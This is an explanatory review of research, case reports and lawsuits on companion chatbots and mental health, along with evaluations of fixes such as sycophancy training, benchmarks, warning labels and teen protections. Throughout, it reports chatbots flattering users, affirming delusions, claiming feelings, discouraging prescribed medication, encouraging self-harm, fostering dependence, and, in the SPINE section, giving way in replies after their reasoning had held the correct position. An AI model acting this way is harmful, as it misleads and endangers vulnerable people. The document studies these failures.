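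Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial of texting strangers, ran another 12-month panel. Zhang and colleagues count it among the studies that link AI companionship with greater loneliness. A panel can test whether a person's chatbot use in one survey predicts loneliness in the next, and whether loneliness predicts later use. If both are true, lonely people turn to chatbots and then become a little lonelier. Events between surveys can still make the results misleading, so panels are most convincing when experiments agree with them. In two experiments that agree with this panel, people became lonelier when researchers assigned them daily personal conversations with AI, and less lonely during two weeks without it.

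### Users who say Replika stopped suicidal thoughts

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, notes that 90% of the students were lonely and that 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot.

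Thirty people is a lot if each might otherwise have died. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. A suicidal person may have nobody else to talk to at two in the morning, and getting through the night matters because suicidal crises often pass.

But the survey reached only people who were alive and still using Replika, so it missed anyone who felt worse and deleted the app, and anyone who died. No survey could reach the users whose deaths led to lawsuits. The survey also can't show what the thirty would have done without Replika. Some might have phoned a friend or a helpline, or recovered on their own. Their accounts are good evidence that a companion chatbot can help a suicidal person, but not that such apps prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

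At the time, Replika used an early language model and many scripted replies, so its successes may not carry over to today's chatbots.

### Grief after an update

Changes to companion apps can hurt their users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research by De Freitas and colleagues into two updates. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

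The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

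People complain online after almost any unpopular update, and those who are happy with it have little reason to post, so the rise in negative posts is weak evidence of how the average user felt. The descriptions of loss are more informative, because people don't usually mourn changes to ordinary software. De Freitas cautioned that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most.

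De Freitas told Boles that attachment isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. The danger is that a company can change or remove the chatbot whenever it likes. Replika users had no way to reach the earlier version of their chatbot, whereas a person who moves away can still phone. This is a problem for developers, because an update that makes a chatbot less sycophantic may be good for most people but distress those who rely on its warmth.

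### Is it addiction?

Researchers who call heavy chatbot use an addiction often rely on six signs proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood. They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse).

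Shen and colleagues found signs like these in 334 Reddit posts and comments, including conflict and repeated failed attempts to quit. They describe three patterns. Some people lose themselves in role-play stories, some treat the chatbot as a friend or partner, and some can't stop asking it questions. In all three patterns, users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. The strategies that people found helpful differed between the patterns. For example, a substitute activity may work better for those caught up in role-play.

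The researchers found the posts by searching for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", so most of the writers already thought they had a problem. The study therefore can't show how common the problem is, and nobody assessed the writers against a clinical definition. But critics had said there was too little evidence of people suffering real consequences, and first-hand accounts of failed attempts to quit partly answer this criticism.

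In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts and inferred signs of addiction from the text. The signs varied with the chatbot's role. For romantic partners, the most notable were changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to the user's life was more common with chatbots that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). This is surprising, since a coach seems more wholesome than a romantic partner, but people may notice disruption more readily when they turned to the chatbot to improve their lives.

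Some of these signs are weak evidence of addiction. Mood change is one, since a phone call to a sister also changes a person's mood. Agarwal and colleagues relabelled tolerance as attachment to the chatbot, but a person can be deeply attached to someone without needing to see more and more of them.

In a review that Dolan reported in December 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues mainly criticised the loose use of terms. They examined 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded that none of the evidence amounted to a distinct behavioural addiction. By their standard, relying on a chatbot for reassurance can count as addiction only if the person also loses control or keeps using it despite real harm. The evidence also fell short of attachment in the strict psychological sense, which requires a person to want to stay close to the chatbot, turn to it in distress,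 feel secure enough because of it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it.

The review covers work only up to 2025, and the researchers don't claim it is exhaustive. It mixes animal-like care robots with modern chatbots, although the researchers analysed them separately. Some of the original search records had been lost. Because most of the twelve studies didn't test for addiction, they can't rule it out.

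The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Some people clearly feel unable to stop and say it is harming them, but nobody has yet shown that they have a distinct disorder or counted them. To do that, clinicians would need to interview heavy users, assess how their work, sleep and relationships are affected, and see whether the problem persists. Someone who stays up with a chatbot until four in the morning and keeps missing lectures could use help whether or not they have a disorder. But it would be a mistake to treat a housebound widow's nightly chats as an illness when the rest of her life is going as well as before.

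In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of overreliance on chatbots much more often than visible harm. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. In 63.2% of the conversations, users showed at least one behaviour associated with relying too heavily on a chatbot, such as repeatedly seeking its support. Harm was visible in 10.5%, or 12 conversations, so counting every sign of reliance as harm would have made the problem look six times as large. The harm figure is probably too low, because some harm never appears in a transcript, and people who donate their chats may not be typical.

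## Case reports and lawsuits

In a case report, doctors describe one patient's symptoms, history and treatment, and what might have caused the illness. A good report can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 60-year-old man who took sodium bromide as a salt substitute after a chatbot gave him false information. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate. Bromide poisoning is known to cause both symptoms, so each step from the advice to the illness is plausible. But the case can't show how many people get such advice, or whether he would have found the same idea on a website.

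Most published cases involve delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against them. In these cases, it is much harder to trace how chatbot use led to illness.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions. She had depression and anxiety, and took a stimulant for ADHD. After losing about 36 hours of sleep while on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night, and it told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. It added, "You're not crazy. You're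 not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother. She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

Three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, the delusions returned. This seems to fit the pattern doctors look for when they suspect a drug of causing a side effect: the effect fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep on a trip. ChatGPT was by then running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this makes the chatbot's role look more coincidental, but they still conclude from the chat logs that it helped the first delusions to form.

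In other cases the chatbot may have interfered with treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had barely improved after six weeks of treatment for a first psychosis and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to Abesadze and colleagues, the chatbot, which he called Noah, endorsed his fear of medication and encouraged him not to take it. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

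*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, and doctors checked extensively for a physical illness.

Such reports are hard to count. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 cases, but their list includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of press stories, so it isn't a count of 35 patients.

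### The proposed feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) takes its name from a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The paper describes a similar loop between a user and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and writes with more conviction. The chatbot's next reply draws on those messages, so it supports the suspicion more strongly. Across 300 simulations, paranoia in the user increased paranoia in the chatbot and vice versa. This shows that the loop is possible, but real people may have friends, doubts or jobs that interrupt it.

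A sycophantic chatbot doesn't even need to lie. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and finds that a chatbot can mislead them by selecting only facts that support their suspicion. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are watching him, which is odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. If he takes them for a fair sample, each one doubles the odds:

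1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9

His confidence is now 78%. A chatbot that also mentioned the facts on the other side might have left him where he started.

A rival explanation is that the illness drives the conversation and the chatbot's replies make little difference. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that the evidence had not yet ruled this out. Both explanations predict transcripts in which a user grows more deluded as the chatbot agrees.

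### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages collected from 19 people, or their families, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 had died by suicide. An LLM labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though this includes summarising what the user had just said, which good therapists also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of the messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within three messages. Conversations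 went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, though people who are falling in love with a chatbot would probably keep talking anyway.

The researchers manually checked the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. It responded worse to 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violence, giving 33% in one place and 17% in another.

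All the logs came from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or a family member, and there was no comparison group. Moore and colleagues can therefore describe what happens in a spiral, but they can't tell which of these features distinguish it from long, odd conversations that are harmless.

### A new disorder?

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the press began to write about "AI psychosis", but he said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'* (2026) that it never came. He considers it very rare for a chatbot to trigger psychosis in a healthy person, and complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. He and two co-authors proposed sorting cases by the role the chatbot played.

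Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied this scheme to the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychosis in someone previously healthy | 3 |
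| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly. People may be most vulnerable early in the illness. But 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, so few had been entirely well before.

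Twenty-eight patients is 0.013% of the total, surely an undercount, because the search could find only cases that a clinician had written down. A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, 11 of them through delusions. It also found 32 who used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, called the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, but stressed that the study didn't prove that chatbots had caused any of the harm.

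Østergaard and Torous disagree about how common the problem is, but both explain it without a new diagnosis. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technology into their delusions. Torous sees one real difference in that chatbots do talk back, whereas a psychiatrist can tell a patient that the television isn't talking to him.

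### The lawsuits

**Garcia v. Character Technologies.** Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with its characters. She alleged that the company had built an addictive and manipulative product and offered it to children. The company denied liability and argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on what caused the death.

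**Raine v. OpenAI.** Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Much of both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in its other messages.

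More private suits have followed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had brought a dozen with other lawyers in California before it filed four more on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A California court is handling many of the suits together. One of the new suits concerns a 15-year-old who died, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

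Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints aren't eight independent investigations. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others, and they cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent on it. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, authorities or friends. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how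 ChatGPT works.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. The company pointed to its protections for teenagers and said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures help describe the typical teenager but give little information about the few who use ChatGPT for hours. Teenagers who use it for homework can also confide in it. As of mid-October 2026, the claims by Florida and the eight other states were all awaiting consideration in state courts.

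The state suits may be easier to win than the private ones. A state can generally win a consumer protection case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, whereas a bereaved family usually has to prove that the product caused the death.

### What court files add

A complaint can quote months of private messages. If a case reaches discovery, each side must also hand over relevant internal documents, which in these cases could include experiments on engagement and warnings from staff. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's targets for daily users came from journalists' interviews and a leaked memo. Documents a company must produce under a court's supervision would be better evidence, but a settlement can keep them from ever becoming public.

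Lawsuits are also a highly selected sample. They require a grave harm, a surviving record and somebody willing to sue. Each side's lawyers then choose what to quote. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a plaintiff could accurately quote the 10% of replies that encouraged or facilitated self-harm, and a company could just as accurately quote the 56% that discouraged it or offered help. A full transcript corrects this selective quoting but still leaves out what the person was saying to other people.

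### Did the chatbot cause it?

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that shows how hard this question is to answer, even with good records. A man in his thirties took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with GPT-4o. By the time his partner and a friend brought him to hospital, he believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI.

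The long conversation with the chatbot may have fed his illness, but it could also have been a symptom, because mania makes people talkative and sleepless. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness, which would normally strengthen the case for a recent trigger, but his heavy drug use was also recent and is the likelier cause. Shah and Morrin call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

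The patient gave his doctors the transcript, so there is a record of what ChatGPT wrote. It told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign that he had some. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it, citing advice from a chatbot.

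A reasonable reply would have been that little sleep, racing ideas and a recent heavy dose of psychedelics are good reasons to suspect mania, and that he should discuss the medicine with the doctors in front of him. The technology could produce such a reply. When he later gave the same prompt to a different language model, it suggested that he see a doctor. The comparison is rough, since one prompt doesn't reproduce a week of conversation. He also might not have listened, because contradicting a delusion often fails.

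A court in a civil case usually asks whether something was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Where science can measure a risk, some American courts have used a simple calculation, in which R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it:

probability that the exposure caused the harm = (R − 1) / R

Suppose that, among people who took those drugs and slept that little, 20 in 1,000 would become manic without a chatbot and 30 in 1,000 would with a flattering one. The risk ratio R is then 1.5, and the probability that the chatbot caused any one of those 30 cases is a third. That probability would exceed one half only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Nobody has measured R for any chatbot. The formula also leaves out cases that would have happened anyway but that the chatbot made longer or worse.

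The answer also depends on which harm is meant. The drugs could well have caused this man's mania on their own. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is stronger for his refusal of the medicine, because he gave ChatGPT's advice as a reason at the time. But the refusal may have done little harm, since he accepted the medicine once he was on the ward and kept recovering after he later stopped taking it against medical advice.

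## Changes to models and products, and whether they work

Developers can change how a model behaves, how the product around it works, or who may use it. They usually test these changes by checking the model's replies, which is quick and cheap. Testing whether the changes leave users better off takes longer and requires a comparison group, so fewer changes have been tested this way.

| Measure | Tested on | Main result |
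|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | People, three weeks | Slightly more satisfaction with social life |
| Less relationship-seeking | People, four weeks | Less attachment, no clear change in well-being |
| Rules against fostering reliance | Model replies | Newer models follow them more often |
| "This chatbot is AI" label | People, one conversation | No detectable effect |
| Warning about sycophancy | People, one conversation | Less trust, about the same influence |
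| No pressure at goodbye | People, one conversation | Shorter chats, no data on well-being |
| Crisis replies and teen protections | Model replies | Fewer bad replies in hard cases |
| Break reminders, notice before a companion changes | Apparently neither | Unknown |

### Training against flattery

One way to reduce sycophancy is to lower the reward for flattering replies. In the chest-pain example, the reassuring answer A scored 0.4 more than the honest answer B, and heavy training (β = 10) made the chatbot give A 96% of the time. If the developer deducts 1 point from A, B scores 0.6 more than A, and the same training makes the chatbot give A only about 0.1% of the time.

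The hard part is recognising flattery, since simply penalising agreement would also discourage a chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests for flattery by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. A model that sides with the speaker both times is flattering at least one of them.

Anthropic tests Claude for sycophancy with automated audits, in which one model plays a user for dozens of exchanges and another grades Claude's replies. The Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

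Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did much worse when they had to take over real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Opus corrected course in 10% of them and Haiku in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback. Users sometimes found this pushback excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus.

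Less flattery seems to help people a little, judging by their satisfaction with their social lives in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with a chatbot.

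The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. A version instructed to flatter more narrowed the gap between people less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot. Ordinary sycophancy therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's advice worse than no advice. But flattery may do more damage in a quarrel with a partner, where people have more pride at stake than in an investment task.

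### Asking for the rating later

A woman whose chatbot supports her decision to leave her boyfriend may give the reply a thumbs-up that night and regret the decision three weeks later. If the developer trained on her later opinion, it would reward advice that still seemed good weeks later. Claude's users gave conversations unusually low ratings only after they had acted on them and regretted it.

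No one seems to have published a test of a model trained this way. Later ratings would be slow to arrive, and people who had stopped using the product would be the least likely to give them. Users might also give good advice a low rating because bad luck led to a poor result.

### How long models hold out

Many older tests of sycophancy challenge the model only once or twice, and recent models pass nearly all of them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. But Claude Haiku 4.5, one of those models, accepted the user's slanted framing of a personal conflict in five of ten cases.

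In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) put models under more pressure by having an LLM play a user who is wrong and never backs down. The simulated user asks a question that rests on a false fact or a stereotype, then argues with the model for up to 25 turns. The researchers say a model has collapsed when it asserts the false claim as its own view.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
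|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have biased its own result, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few people would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, one of the topics, but someone with a delusion or a grievance might argue for much longer. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with the model giving way, and its position weakened in 44% of the turns that used one.

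Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the collapses the researchers analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Giving such a model more knowledge won't help much if its training still favours pleasing the user.

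Benchmarks usually test a model through its developer interface, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared sycophancy in the two for models from four companies and found that it differed. Benchmark scores are therefore only a rough guide to how the app behaves.

### Companions that keep some distance

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a user's growing attachment. An LLM played four users, including a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. Over up to 12 turns, the user might treat the chatbot as a person, express love for it or let it make their decisions. The researchers scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the bond).

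Average scores were 0.14 and 0.26 for two Claude models, about 0.4 for two GPT-5 models, and between 0.80 and 0.99 for two Gemini and two Grok models. These averages include ordinary conversations used for comparison. When users combined all three kinds of pressure, the later replies of some Gemini and Grok models scored above 1.5. One reply to a user from a Grok model read, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

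The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest when the main judge scored the models, but 2.4 times when a second judge, GPT-5.2, did. The main judge was an older Claude model that also played the users, which might have favoured Claude, but GPT-5.2 produced almost the same ranking. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that companies' training choices matter most. The models were those available free in April 2026, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

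A model can score low on the benchmark without being a good companion. Conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 usually ended early because it kept refusing the user's advances, and the benchmark can't show how a real widower would react to that. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate real support, such as knowing when to challenge someone, from a show of warmth. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

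The best evidence from human participants is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which less relationship-seeking models produced less attachment and were just as helpful. They also made people slightly less comfortable disclosing personal information, which is good for privacy but could be a drawback for someone who needs to talk. Between 2023 and 2025, models on the market became more relationship-seeking, by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale.

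### Written rules and retraining

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not flatter people or foster reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other support.

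Such rules matter only if training makes the model follow them. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says this cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports how often replies followed the rules in OpenAI's tests:

| Subject | Before | After |
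|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 50% | 97% |

Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different older models, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on a company's automated grading alone. The tests also use unusually hard cases. OpenAI says many are very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

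A later model can lose some of these gains. In 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, but other companies that build products on the same models don't automatically get those instructions.

### Labels and reminders

The simplest product change is to remind people that they are talking to a machine. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

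Other participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner and were less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they felt almost as sure that they were in the right (a difference of 0.08, which could be due to chance) and were no more willing to make peace. A small benefit is still possible, but there is a risk that companies will add a warning instead of making their chatbots less flattering.

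People already know they are talking to an AI without being told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98% of those who saw no label said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30% of them remembered a label that hadn't been there. It also found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Perhaps people resist somebody who is trying to change their mind more readily than somebody who agrees with them. But the conflict-of-interest warning in the fund experiment didn't work.

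In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders can hurt isolated people. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens their attachment, and a reminder may not weaken it. For somebody whose only support is a chatbot, a reminder "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". They warn that, in the worst case, a person might see dying as a way to join the chatbot.

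The harm is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because this is an opinion paper and the banner experiment didn't select participants for being isolated. A company could reduce the risk by pausing automatic reminders during distressing conversations. It could also train the model not to claim feelings, since a banner above the conversation contradicts such claims but doesn't stop the model from making them.

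### Breaks, limits and endings

Break reminders interrupt a long session and leave the user to decide whether to go on. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several designs from earlier research, such as a screen that gradually fades and a box that appears after 20 minutes asking whether to exit. There seems to be no published trial of break reminders in chatbots. People may learn to dismiss the reminders, and one could interrupt someone who is describing a crisis.

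Some companies have introduced firmer limits on use. OpenAI lets parents set Quiet Hours on a teenager's account, and Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. The closest evidence that limits could help is the trial in which two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness, but those participants were adult volunteers whom the researchers paid to stop using AI.

Removing guilt and teasing from a chatbot's goodbyes should be easy, since the wellness app Flourish already avoids them, but the company would lose some engagement.

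Companies could also give notice before they change or close a companion. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users grieved, as Replika's users did, and some had anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Notice would let people say goodbye, save their conversations and arrange other support. It wouldn't prevent all the distress, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew the end was coming and still grew sadder.

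### Spotting people at risk

Claude's app uses a classifier to scan conversations for signs of suicide risk. When it finds them, a banner offers helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier raises false alarms or misses cases, but it does report how well the models reply.

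| Test of replies about suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a troubled conversation midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on the single-message test, but the longer tests show clear differences between them. The two newer models refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, so their caution doesn't seem to hinder other users. These figures don't measure whether anyone phoned a helpline or was safer as a result.

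Dependence is harder to detect than a crisis because each message can look harmless. In the companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% of users' messages contained a sign of overreliance. Freely available models could detect 12 of the 14 kinds of sign satisfactorily, though some kinds appeared in only a few users' messages. The researchers want chatbots to respond in stages to recurring patterns. A chatbot might first ask whether the user has told a friend, and suggest a break only if the pattern continued.

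*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a separate system that supervises a companion chatbot. Its test used 100 single messages, so it couldn't show whether the system catches gradual changes. GPT-6 Astra can use safety signals from several conversations, and OpenAI reports significant gains on cases where no single message reveals the danger.

### Teenagers

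OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The chatbot also reminds them that it is an AI and to take breaks, and steers those who want quick homework answers towards working through the problem.

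Age prediction relies on clues such as the topics a person discusses, the time of day and the age of the account. TestingCatalog (2026) reports that adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can regain full access with a selfie check. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes, but its launch announcement gives no error rates.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system flags 90% of them as teenagers, along with 5% of the adults. Then 90 teenagers and 45 adults get the teen version, while 10 teenagers get the adult version. Stricter settings would catch more teenagers but make more adults choose between a restricted chatbot and handing over a photograph. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, so it doesn't offer a teen version, but it mostly relies on them to give their age truthfully when they sign up.

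Parents who link their account to their child's can change settings and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, including new alerts about eating disorders. They can't read the chats, which protects a teenager who needs to ask something in private, but parents then depend on the software to detect danger. An outside test found that the suicide alerts had failed. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a November 2025 test of the previous controls that found weak age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content.

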